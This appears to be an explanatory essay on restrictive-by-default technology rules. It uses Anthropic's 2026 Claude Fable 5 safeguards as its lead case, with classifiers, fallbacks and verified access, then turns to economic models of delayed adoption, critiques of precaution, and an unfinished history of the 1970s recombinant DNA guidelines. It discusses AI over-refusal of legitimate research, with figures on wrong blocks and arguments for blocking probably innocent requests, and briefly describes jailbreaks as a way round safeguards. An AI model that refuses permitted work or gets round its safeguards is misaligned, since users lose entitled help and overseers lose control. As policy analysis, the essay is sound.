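# Starting a new technology with strict limits and loosening them later: the historical record, the argument and the objections

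## What it means to start strict and loosen later

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all questions about biology blocked. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that the limits were stricter than ideal and that it aimed to narrow them later.

People often claim that new and possibly dangerous technologies start under cautious rules, which are relaxed as experience accumulates. AI companies use this idea to explain why a system will not help with legitimate work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives a similar explanation in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It says it takes a "conservative approach" to dual-use requests, which could serve beneficial or harmful ends, and concedes that this creates friction for some researchers with good purposes. We can judge whether history supports such explanations only if the pattern is defined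 precisely enough that a case could fail to fit it.

### The pattern and its neighbours

Starting strict and loosening later means first setting a limit stricter than the people who set it expect to need permanently. They then loosen it because of what they learn about the danger or the limit from use, testing or research. A restrictive default is a limit that applies to everyone at launch unless someone grants an exception. Loosening is any later change that permits more uses or more users.

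Whoever sets a strict limit must put the expectation of loosening it on record beforehand, since after any relaxation someone can describe the early strictness as a planned first step. Anthropic meets this condition through its announcement and through Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, a launch-day report in which Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, called the company "deliberately more conservative" at launch. The company also told Axios that it expected wrong blocks to decline. It is harder to show that a limit was loosened because of what people learned. A limit can also disappear because competitors ignored it, enforcement collapsed, or its opponents won an election. Loosenings of that kind are not evidence that a strict start lets people learn how to make a better rule.

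A permanent ban can look the same on the first day as a limit meant to be loosened later. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons on its earlier models, and nothing in the Fable 5 announcement suggests that it plans to allow those. It promised to shrink only the wider block around them.

An unfinished product is also different from a restrictive default, because its maker cannot yet offer something that the setter of a restrictive default could offer but chooses not to. At the Fable 5 launch, for example, Anthropic included the model in its subscription plans for two weeks, planned to remove it on June 23, and aimed to restore it once the company had enough computing capacity. That restriction could end without anyone learning more about the model's dangers.

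The biology block is harder to classify than it looks. The model was finished, and Anthropic offered the same underlying model to a small group under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. But the filter was still imprecise, and according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a better one would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Some of the later loosening was therefore the completion of a tool that Anthropic had shipped early. The block still fits the pattern of starting strict, because Anthropic chose to let the imprecise filter block too much rather than too little.

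The opposite order is to release a technology with few limits and tighten them when it causes harm or people fear it will. Which order a case shows can depend on the starting point. Fable 5's biology limits have loosened since June 2026, but its launch was a sharp tightening compared with earlier Claude models, which blocked only the narrow weapons-related set. Anyone who claims that "AI limits are loosening" therefore has to specify whether they mean one model or a line of models.

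Staged release, in which a developer publishes a system in steps with a review between them, is similar to starting strict and loosening later. Anthropic did something like it in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of this capability level, only to selected cyber defenders and operators of critical software. That release limited who received the system, while the limits on Fable 5 applied to what the system would do for its users.

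### Two ways for a limit to go wrong

Suppose a shop may not sell alcohol to anyone under 18, and the cashier has to judge age by looking. If the cashier turns away a 24-year-old woman, the limit has blocked a legitimate use, which is a false positive. If the cashier serves a 17-year-old boy, the limit has let a harmful use through, which is a false negative.

Now suppose the manager tells the cashier to refuse anyone who looks younger than 25. The manager knows that most people who look 22 are adults and accepts losing their business. Refusing these customers, who are probably adults, provides a safety margin. In an AI system, the safety margin consists of probably harmless requests that the developer deliberately sets the filter to block. Lowering the cut-off to 21 would let the cashier serve more adults, but also more 17-year-olds. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases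 the other, so reducing both requires a cashier who judges age more accurately.

When harmful uses are rare, most blocks will be mistakes even if the filter is fairly good. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 9 of those 10 along with 5% of the harmless requests. It then blocks about 500 harmless requests, so about 98% of its blocks are mistakes. A collection of absurd refusals posted online is therefore weak evidence that a filter is badly built.

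A low overall rate of blocking is also a weak defence. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure was nearly irrelevant to a working biologist, because the safeguards could have blocked almost every biology question and still stayed under 5% if few sessions involved biology.

### How an AI company blocks a question

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what text comes next. This is enough for it to answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, of which there are often billions. Training can also teach a model to decline certain requests. Researchers call declining a harmless request over-refusal.

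Fable 5's biology limits work mainly through a classifier, a smaller, separate automated system that checks whether requests and answers fall in a blocked category. Anthropic writes the classifier's rules in a document it calls a constitution, prepares training data from those rules, and trains the classifier on that data.

When the classifier fires, the system usually passes the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, a step known as a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that wrote the answer, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. When the classifier fires by mistake, a fallback does less harm than a refusal.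 Someone asking about a blood test probably loses little by getting the second-best model, but a chemist designing a drug loses exactly the ability that made the new model attractive.

Visible blocks also matter for the learning period, because Anthropic uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow its filters, and users can't report a block they can't see. Fable 5 launched with one set of hidden safeguards, which covered work on building advanced AI models. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible and that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". The change gave users a way to contest the limit, although it permitted no new uses.

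The shop example leaves out that people actively search for false negatives. A filter that missed almost nothing in testing may miss more after launch, once thousands of people have tried to defeat it, so experience can give a developer reason to tighten its limits as easily as to loosen them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough to develop that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

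All of this assumes that users reach the model through the developer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run the model without the developer's limits. A summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace. The developer can test the model before publishing it, or keep it closed and open it later, but cannot withdraw copies that other people already have or add a filter to them.

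### Four ways to loosen

The shop manager who wants to turn away fewer adults could lower the cutoff from 25 to 21, exempt a class of goods such as alcohol-free beer, serve anyone who shows identification, or train the cashiers to judge ages better. Limits on technologies loosen in the same four ways, and the choice among them affects who benefits and what people have to learn first.

Raising a numerical limit, such as how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport or how long an encryption key may be, is the easiest way to loosen a rule and observe the effect. A regulator can raise the limit in small steps and watch what happens after each, but the same limit applies to careful and careless users.

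Exempting a class of uses from a limit requires a definition that people cannot easily get around by relabelling what they do. In September 2026, with the update described in *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic began to let the model search for software vulnerabilities, which defenders need to do. Anthropic continued to redirect requests to write exploits, the programs that use a vulnerability to break in.

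Verified access keeps the public limit in place but loosens it for people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get the more permissive version. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists could apply for the successor through two verification programmes. A company can truthfully report this as a loosening while most of its customers notice no change. Verified access also favours people backed by an institution. OpenAI, for example, restricts its life-science programme to select institutions that already have service agreements with it.

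The last way is to tell harmful from harmless uses more accurately. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained its biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back. The company could make this change without concluding that biology was less dangerous than it had thought, because the filter had improved. This matters when comparing AI with older technologies, whose limits may have been loosened because people discovered that the hazard was smaller than they had feared.

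In practice developers combine these methods, and a single figure may not separate their effects. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session in its programming tool. It attributed part of the drop to the new permission to look for vulnerabilities, but the figure doesn't show how much came from better sorting. A fall in blocks also doesn't show how many harmful requests now get through. For the biology update, Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which is reassuring but doesn't specify how often.

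### Who sets the limit, and who can lift it

A firm, a regulator or a legislature can set a restrictive default. A firm can change its settings within hours. A regulator can amend its rules within its legal powers, usually after collecting evidence and hearing objections. A limit in a statute normally stays until legislators pass another statute, whatever people learn in the meantime, unless the original statute lets an agency adjust it.

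Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a commentary on the launch, calls the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but says imposing them was "definitely within [Anthropic's] power". The same freedom lets a firm drop a limit because a rival has dropped its own, without having to hold a hearing or publish the evidence. Being able to change company limits quickly is an advantage only if the reasons for changing them are good.

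Several bodies can also limit the same technology, and users then have access only if all of them permit it. Soon after launch, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, following a US government export control directive against access by foreign nationals. It restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the government approved. During that period, Anthropic could not have restored general access by loosening its own limits, however good its classifiers were.

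In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux from when the models were offline, an anonymous biologist warns of a larger danger, that a firm which advertises the risks of its own product invites the state to turn temporary caution into law. The post asks readers to imagine a rule that every future model must carry Fable 5's launch-day biology filters, which by its account blocked undergraduate coursework and questions about personal health. The export controls are weak support for the fear that limits will become permanent, since the government lifted them and Fable 5 was back in use by August. But an executive directive is much easier to withdraw than a statute, so the objection would have more force against a law that copied the launch settings.

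### Why the cases have to include failures

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that AI at its current stage is most like cars, airplanes or drugs, and that governments should model AI regulation on the US Federal Aviation Administration. The guest post on Cremieux quotes this passage and calls the argument compelling "only in the most superficial reading". It also quotes Amodei comparing AI to nuclear weapons. The choice of precedent affects how much loosening to expect, because cars, airplanes and medicines reached billions of people under regulation, while no government has ever allowed private buyers to own nuclear weapons.

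This problem is not limited to one executive's analogies. Any list of technologies chosen because they began under strict limits, loosened and turned out well will fit that pattern. Such a list cannot show how often strict limits loosen, because it leaves out technologies whose limits never loosened. It also cannot show that the strictness helped, because it leaves out technologies that began with few limits and did just as well.

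The cases therefore need to include limits that remained after there was no longer any reason for them, limits that people removed for reasons unrelated to safety, and products that spread without limits until the harm became clear. Each kind of case could count against a different part of the claim. For example, a limit that stayed in force after the danger had passed is evidence against the assumption that people who set limits revisit them once they know more.

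Even when cases are better selected, it is hard to tell in hindsight whether a strict limit was needed. A decade without harm after the limit could mean that the danger was always small or that the limit worked. People blocked by a limit know it and can complain, but those it spared from harm usually cannot know that it did. Cases in which somebody measured the danger separately from the limit, by experiment or by counting failures, therefore deserve more weight than cases in which nothing bad happened.

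## The argument for starting strict, and the conditions it depends on

The argument for starting strict is that people who restrict a technology that turns out to be safe lose some benefits but can loosen the limits later, whereas people who open one that turns out to be dangerous may be unable to undo the damage. If they also expect to know more later, restricting first has a value beyond the harm it prevents in the meantime, because it leaves them free to choose either way once they know more. Economists call this option value.

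### What waiting is worth

The idea comes from economic work on land and conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will later value it in its wild state. Land left wild can still be developed later, but development can't be undone. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally involve some restriction of the activity. Henry made a related argument the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, which calls this "the irreversibility effect". A reading list from the Maxwell School at Syracuse University summarizes Arrow and Fisher's result as a case for converting land more slowly, which is weaker than a case for a ban.

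An invented two-year example shows how the argument works. Open use of a new technology is worth 10 a year, and restricted use is worth 4. There is a 10% chance that the technology has a hazard that would cause a single irreversible loss of 100 under open use. One year of restricted use reveals whether the hazard is real.

Opening at once brings 10 in each of the two years and an average loss of 10, so it is worth 10 + 10 − 10 = 10. Starting strict brings 4 in the first year. In the second year, there is a 90% chance that people have found no hazard and can open the technology, which brings 10, and a 10% chance that they have found one and keep the restriction, which brings 4. Starting strict is therefore worth 4 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 13.4 on average, more than opening at once.

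Starting strict is better only because people can loosen the limit later. Restricting the technology in both years, whatever the first year shows, is worth 8, which is less than opening at once. The option to loosen adds the other 5.4. The result doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk, since the calculation only compares averages. It also holds under fairly large changes in the numbers. With a loss of 100, starting strict is better whenever the chance of a hazard is above about 6%. With a 10% chance, it is better whenever the loss is above 66.

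### Three ways the argument fails

If people learn nothing from the restricted year, opening at once is better. They face the same 10% chance in the second year as in the first, and the best they can do after a strict start is to stay restricted, for a total of 8, compared with 10 for opening at once. Suppose instead that the restricted year exposes a real hazard only some of the time, and people open the technology in the second year unless they have found one. Starting strict is then better only if the restricted year exposes a real hazard at least 64% of the time.

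This condition is hard to meet because a limit that works also prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. Someone has to look for evidence of the danger in other ways, such as running experiments or giving a small group access and watching what happens.

The argument also fails if the harm is small enough to bear and people can stop it. Suppose a real hazard causes a loss of 20 in each year of open use. The harm is apparent in the first year, and people can then restrict the technology. Opening at once is worth 8 in the first year, which is 10 minus a 10% chance of losing 20. It is worth 9.4 in the second, when people restrict the technology only if it has done harm. The total is 17.4, compared with 13.4 from starting strict, so under these conditions it is better to open at once and learn from any harm that occurs.

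Finally, people may fail to remove a restriction that they know is needless. If this happens with probability *q*, starting strict is worth 13.4 − 5.4*q*, which falls below 10 once *q* exceeds about 0.63. The 5.4 is the value of the option to loosen, as before, which is lost if the limit never loosens. In this example, starting strict can still be the better choice even if needless restrictions often remain. But the calculation counts only one year of needless restriction, and each further year would add to the loss.

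### When to block a single request

An AI company faces a similar trade-off each time its filter judges a request. Let *p* be the probability that the request is harmful, *B* the value of answering a legitimate request, and *H* the harm from answering a harmful one. Answering is then worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH* on average, while blocking is worth nothing. The average is positive when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*), so the company should answer requests below that threshold and block those above it.

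The reasoning behind a safety margin is that a large enough harm justifies blocking requests that are probably innocent. If the harm is 999 times the value of a legitimate answer, a filter should block any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, including one that is 99.8% likely to be innocent.

*H* is the weak point because nobody has observed the harm from a catastrophe that has not happened. A company that raises its estimate of *H* tenfold lowers the threshold to about 1 in 10,000, so anyone free to pick *H* can justify blocking almost anything. It helps to count only the harm that the block prevents. If nine in ten people with harmful aims would succeed anyway with another tool, *H* shrinks to a tenth and the threshold rises to about 1 in 100.

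*B* should likewise count only what the legitimate user loses. If a blocked request falls back to a weaker model that gives the user 90% of the value, the user loses only a tenth as much, and the threshold drops to about 1 in 10,000. The rule therefore justifies more wrong blocks when there is a fallback. It is also limited because it treats requests one at a time, while an attacker can split a project into many innocent-looking questions or try a hundred phrasings of the same one.

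### Two meanings of "fewer false positives"

The filter from the previous section received 10,000 requests, blocked 9 of the 10 harmful ones, and wrongly blocked about 500 harmless ones. Suppose its developer announces that it has halved the wrong blocks to 250. The developer might have raised the threshold for blocking, so that the filter now blocks only 8 of the 10 harmful requests, or built a better classifier that still blocks 9.

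If *H* is 999*B*, raising the threshold gains 250*B* from extra legitimate answers but loses 999*B* from one extra harmful answer. The better classifier gains the same 250*B* without letting more harm through. The announcement would read the same in both cases, so to tell which change was made, an outsider needs to know what share of harmful requests got through before and after.

Raising the threshold would be worthwhile if research showed that the harm was only 99*B*, because the same move would then gain 151*B* on balance. During a strict period, a developer can therefore learn how dangerous the blocked material is, which helps it decide where to put the threshold, and also how to sort requests more accurately. The evidence for each comes from different places, and economists who have modelled the problem disagree sharply about where people get the evidence of danger.

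### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend the argument for waiting from a single decision to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, with damage proportional to its capabilities, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. With each year that passes without a disaster, society learns that one is less likely to come, no matter how many sectors have switched.

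The best policy in this model lets a sector switch to the new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss. The sectors that could do the least damage switch first, and adoption starts slowly and speeds up later. In one illustration, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors that have switched are unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is disastrous has fallen only to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

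If the technology improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. In the model, faster improvement is a reason for slower adoption because it also makes an eventual disaster worse, and because a short delay gives up little compared with a very large future benefit. This result depends on the damage being large. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason for faster adoption, although the best path is still gradual.

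Firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government that cannot tailor taxes can still improve on doing nothing by starting strict in the most dangerous sectors, barring them from the technology until a set date, while leaving the others free.

Acemoglu and Lensman say the values they fed into the model are hugely uncertain, so the figures of 40 and 60 years should not be read as forecasts. They also concede that faster adoption can be best if regulation can prevent misuse, and that early adoption might help people learn.

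### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers that last possibility and gives nearly the opposite advice. In his model, people can discover harm only where the technology is used, and if everyone uses it for one period, they learn for certain whether it is harmful.

Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 a year, with a 50% chance that it also does harm of 25 a year. Over one year, adopting it loses 2.5 on average. But after that year, people know whether it is harmful. If they can then withdraw it if it is, the second year is worth 5 on average, and the two years together are worth 2.5. In this case, it is worth adopting the technology to find out whether it is harmful, even though people expect a loss in the first year.

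When people cannot withdraw the technology, the best choice may lie between adopting it everywhere at once and never adopting it. If the benefit and harm stay the same but the chance of harm falls to 42%, adopting everywhere at once loses about 1 over the two years, and never adopting gains nothing. Adopting in half the economy first, and in the rest only if no harm appears, gains about 0.8.

Gans compares the best rate of early adoption with what the best rate would be if nobody could learn anything. He calls learning that needs no real-world use "lab learning". An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

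| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the lab, or by waiting | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

In this model, learning is therefore a reason to delay only when people cannot reverse adoption. Delaying all use until more is known also requires a way to learn about the technology without using it. Gans accepts that testing is often enough for medicines and building materials, because they behave in use much as they do in tests. He expects laboratory results to be less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the technology.

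Tests can also mislead for more ordinary reasons. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when Epic validated it internally, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in testing its predictions relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Waiting longer would not have exposed that mistake without a trial in real wards.

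In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate), Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. Such experiments don't require opening the technology to everyone. A strict start could count as one if it gives a few hospitals or laboratories real access, but not if it blocks everyone equally.

### Learning that the regulator cannot see

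In both of those models, everybody learns the same things at the same time. Koh and Sanguanmoo drop this assumption in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024). In their model, a firm learns privately about a technology while developing it, and is more willing than the regulator to take risks, perhaps because others would bear part of the harm or because it is racing rivals. The regulator does not know how fast the firm learns, or whether it learns at all. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives the regulator the best result in the worst case.

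They propose a hard limit on how far the firm may go, with no tax on each step below the limit. Leaving out the tax keeps the firm responsive to bad news. If a firm that likes risk more than the regulator does decides to stop, the regulator would have wanted to stop too, had it known what the firm knew. A tax on each step would make that inference less reliable, because the firm might stop to avoid the tax.

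The hard limit guards against "weak optimism". Each month without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident, which is enough for it to carry on but would not persuade a more cautious regulator with the same information. From outside, this looks the same as well-founded confidence, so a regulator that loosens limits because the firm is confident will sometimes do so at the worst moment.

In the November 2025 version of the paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo let the limit rise or fall as the regulator's knowledge changes. They are answering Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has written that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. They argue that without strict regulation, "a little learning is dangerous" and can lead to worse outcomes than no learning at all. They show only that such a pattern of learning is possible, fits technologies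 whose harms are rare and extreme, and would be very harmful. They don't show that AI companies are in this position.

Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try out new products under relaxed rules. Real sandboxes have given the theory little support so far. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, Allen (2025) reviewed the first decade of sandboxes and found evidence that they benefit the firms that take part, but the evidence did not show whether the resulting products are good for anyone else.

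### Where the models conflict

The models differ on how much a year without harm shows about a technology's safety. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, such a year lowers the estimated danger whatever people did during it. In Gans's model, it is weak evidence of safety if hardly anyone used the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo would let a regulator relax a limit based on the regulator's own evidence, but they warn that a year without harm may only have made the firm more willing to take risks.

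They also disagree about the best tool. Acemoglu and Lensman favour taxes where a government can tailor them. Koh and Sanguanmoo answer that taxes can perform very badly when the regulator does not know how the firm learns. Gans, in a separate paper, argues that rules that apply after harm occurs, especially liability for firms, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Koh and Sanguanmoo object that such penalties work only if firms push a technology far enough to reveal the harm, whereas regulation is meant to control how far they push it.

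Being clear about what people are trying to learn removes part of the conflict. An AI company can test in a laboratory whether its model gives useful help with a dangerous procedure, but it learns mainly from users which legitimate questions its filter blocks. So it could have good reason to keep the dangerous help restricted while quickly putting the filter into wide use. This works only if the company collects evidence on both the danger and the wrongly blocked questions, and someone outside the company can check the evidence about danger.

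### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not know what effects it will have. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Starting strict is meant to get around this problem by keeping early control in place until the information arrives. If the information comes only from wide use, the approach fails, because the limit prevents people from learning what they need to know to lift it.

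The dilemma applies to limits as well as technologies. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) warn that systems of regulation are harder to change than people expect, and that changing course later can be costly. Firms that have paid to comply with a rule may want to keep it because it deters new competitors, and officials may have built careers on enforcing it. Such resistance raises *q* in the two-year example.

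One remedy is to plan the revision from the start. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends periodic review and updating as the default for emerging technologies, with separate strategies for extreme risks. A review date helps only if somebody brings evidence to the review and has the authority to act on it, because otherwise the rule will simply be renewed.

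### Objections to precaution in general

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people become safer mainly by trial and error. In his view, requiring proof of safety before the first trial amounts to asking for trials without errors, and it prevents people from learning from those errors. He preferred resilience, the ability to notice damage and recover from it, to preventing every harm in advance. Marchant and Stevens (2017) develop the idea of resilience for emerging technologies and include procedures for detecting problems early and adapting decisions to them.

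Wildavsky's argument is strong when errors are small and visible, as in the version of the example where the harm caused a loss of 20 and opening at once was the better choice. It is much weaker when the loss is 100 and irreversible, because a society cannot learn from an error it does not survive. Societies also learn slowly from errors they cannot trace to a cause. His objection therefore defeats a general rule of precaution, but strict limits can still be justified for a few kinds of harm.

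Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position on AI. They want governments to try to reduce uncertainty and to make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks. They argue that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies such as electricity. They do support some limits. They point out that safety rules already slow the use of AI in high-stakes work, and say that people "can and must" regulate new high-stakes areas as they arise.

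Their example of self-driving cars shows limits being loosened gradually. Better technology allowed the cars to drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and so better technology. This took over two decades because safety considerations limited how far developers could expand those conditions in each round. The wider argument, however, depends on a forecast that AI will change the economy over decades. If dangerous uses spread faster than that, people will have less time to build the resilience that the argument relies on.

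The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a different problem in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precaution creates risks too, so a principle that forbids anything risky also forbids the precaution. Delaying a medicine, for instance, can harm the patients who need it. Winter and Bullock use the example of nuclear power. They think heavy regulation kept it expensive, and that the air pollution cheaper nuclear plants would have prevented has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

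The two-year calculation can include losses from restriction. If the restricted year carries a chance of losing 100, starting strict is worse than opening at once when that chance exceeds 3.4%. Because this threshold is low, a comparison that counts only the dangers of the new technology can easily go wrong. Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that ignores the losses from restriction, but it is weaker against an argument that puts figures on those losses and weighs them.

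Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that governments should deal with problems as they come up. According to Winter and Bullock, his approach to AI would have the government enforce existing laws and help industry set voluntary standards. They grant that this approach has a good record in some fields. The US government's light regulation of the early internet looks better in hindsight than its Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The act tried to preempt problems with home taping, but the personal computer soon made it mostly obsolete.

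But they doubt that anyone would extend the principle to private ownership of nuclear weapons, and they expect a truly transformative AI to have military uses of comparable importance. They propose avoiding heavy restrictions for now and putting ample resources into building expertise, access to information and flexible legal powers, so that governments can act well if necessary. This proposal challenges the argument for starting strict more directly than Thierer does, because it offers a way to learn without giving up open use.

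In the same example, suppose people open the technology at once but monitor it, and monitoring sometimes catches a real hazard in time to restrict use before the loss of 100. This approach is better than starting strict if monitoring catches more than about 36% of real hazards in time. Good monitoring could plausibly reach that level for harms that build up gradually, but it could not do so for harms that arrive all at once or for a technology that nobody can recall, such as an open-weight model.

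### Who gets the blame

The calculations so far assume that whoever sets the limit weighs harm and lost benefit fairly. In practice, people punish visible harm and rarely notice a benefit that never arrived. If a regulator approves a product that kills someone, people can identify the victim, the date and the official who signed the approval, whereas usually nobody can name a person who died because a product was blocked.

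Suppose the person who sets the threshold in the blocking rule would take the full blame for any harm but feels only a tenth of the value that legitimate users lose. With *H* at 999*B*, that person will block anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, instead of 1 in 1,000, and may sincerely describe the result as caution.

Blame also makes a limit harder to loosen than to set. Whoever approves the loosening is blamed for the next accident, even if it would have happened anyway, but no one is blamed for leaving the limit in place. This is a reason to expect a high *q* where the possible harm is most frightening, which is also where the argument for a strict start looks strongest.

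Commercial firms are also under pressure to loosen limits. They lose customers when they block too much, and, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, they bear only part of the harm when they block too little. A company that fears a scandal may be too strict about harms that would make the news and too lax about the rest. Publishing the rate of wrong blocks alongside the rate of missed harms would show some of the benefit lost to strict limits, and would give whoever must approve loosening them evidence to cite.

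## Recombinant DNA: laboratory rules loosened by evidence, 1974 to the 1980s

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA, the molecule that carries genes, at chosen points and join pieces from different species. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, Talbot's 1983 account from inside the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes the basic procedure. A researcher takes a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, out of a bacterium, cuts it open with an enzyme and mixes it with cut DNA from a fly, a frog or a person. Some of the loops close again with a piece of foreign DNA inside. The researcher puts these loops back into bacteria, which copy the foreign DNA every time they divide. Bacteria could therefore supply large amounts of a single gene for study, and within a few years researchers had also got them to make proteins such as insulin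 and growth hormone.

The usual host was *Escherichia coli*. Some strains live in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, including ones that cause disease. Biologists feared that a laboratory worker might swallow bacteria carrying a toxin gene or genes from a cancer-causing virus, and that the new DNA would then spread.

The alarm began in 1971, when the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The next step would have put the combination into *E. coli*. Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the dispute, recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that another biologist telephoned Berg in June to object. Berg postponed the *E. coli* step that autumn. Yi, in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), traces both the fear and the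 excitement about recombinant DNA to experiments by two of Berg's graduate students, Janet Mertz and John Morrow. Mertz's plan led to a first meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973. Morrow then worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer on an experiment that put toad DNA into *E. coli*, which copied it.

### A pause and a conference

In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), an open letter now known as the Berg letter. The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first was making plasmids that could give bacteria an antibiotic resistance or toxin-making ability they lacked. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria or other cells. The committee also asked researchers to weigh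 carefully any plans to insert other animal DNA, but did not ask them to stop. It requested NIH guidelines and an international meeting. It conceded that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay or end some worthwhile work.

Nobody had the power to enforce the pause. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed it.

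The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, with about 150 scientists from the United States and twelve other countries. Until then, most discussion of safety had been about keeping organisms inside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on adding a second barrier by using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive if they escaped. This barrier gave the participants a way to restart research while the danger was still unknown.

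On the last morning, the participants agreed overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the organisers' full statement, including James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, and Cohen, who objected to approving a text without seeing its final wording. NIH's new advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The pause had lasted about seven months.

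### The 1976 rules

NIH issued its full Guidelines in June 1976. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped organise Asilomar, wrote in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977) that the hazards were speculative, so containment "should be set high initially" and modified only when substantial new information justified it. NIH also undertook to review the Guidelines at least once a year, and the expectation of loosening was therefore public before anyone knew whether the danger was real.

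Each permitted experiment with *E. coli* had to meet a level of physical containment for the laboratory, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment for the organism, from EK1 to EK3. All three EK levels used K-12, a strain that laboratories had grown since the 1920s and that does not normally settle in the human gut.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice, as in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
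| P2 | P1 plus safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | P2 plus special equipment and a laboratory into which air flows inward |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airtight cabinets, which researchers reach into through glove ports |
| EK1 | K-12 with plasmids or viruses that are unlikely to spread to other bacteria |
| EK2 | A weakened version that, in laboratory tests, very rarely survives outside special conditions |
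| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or primates |

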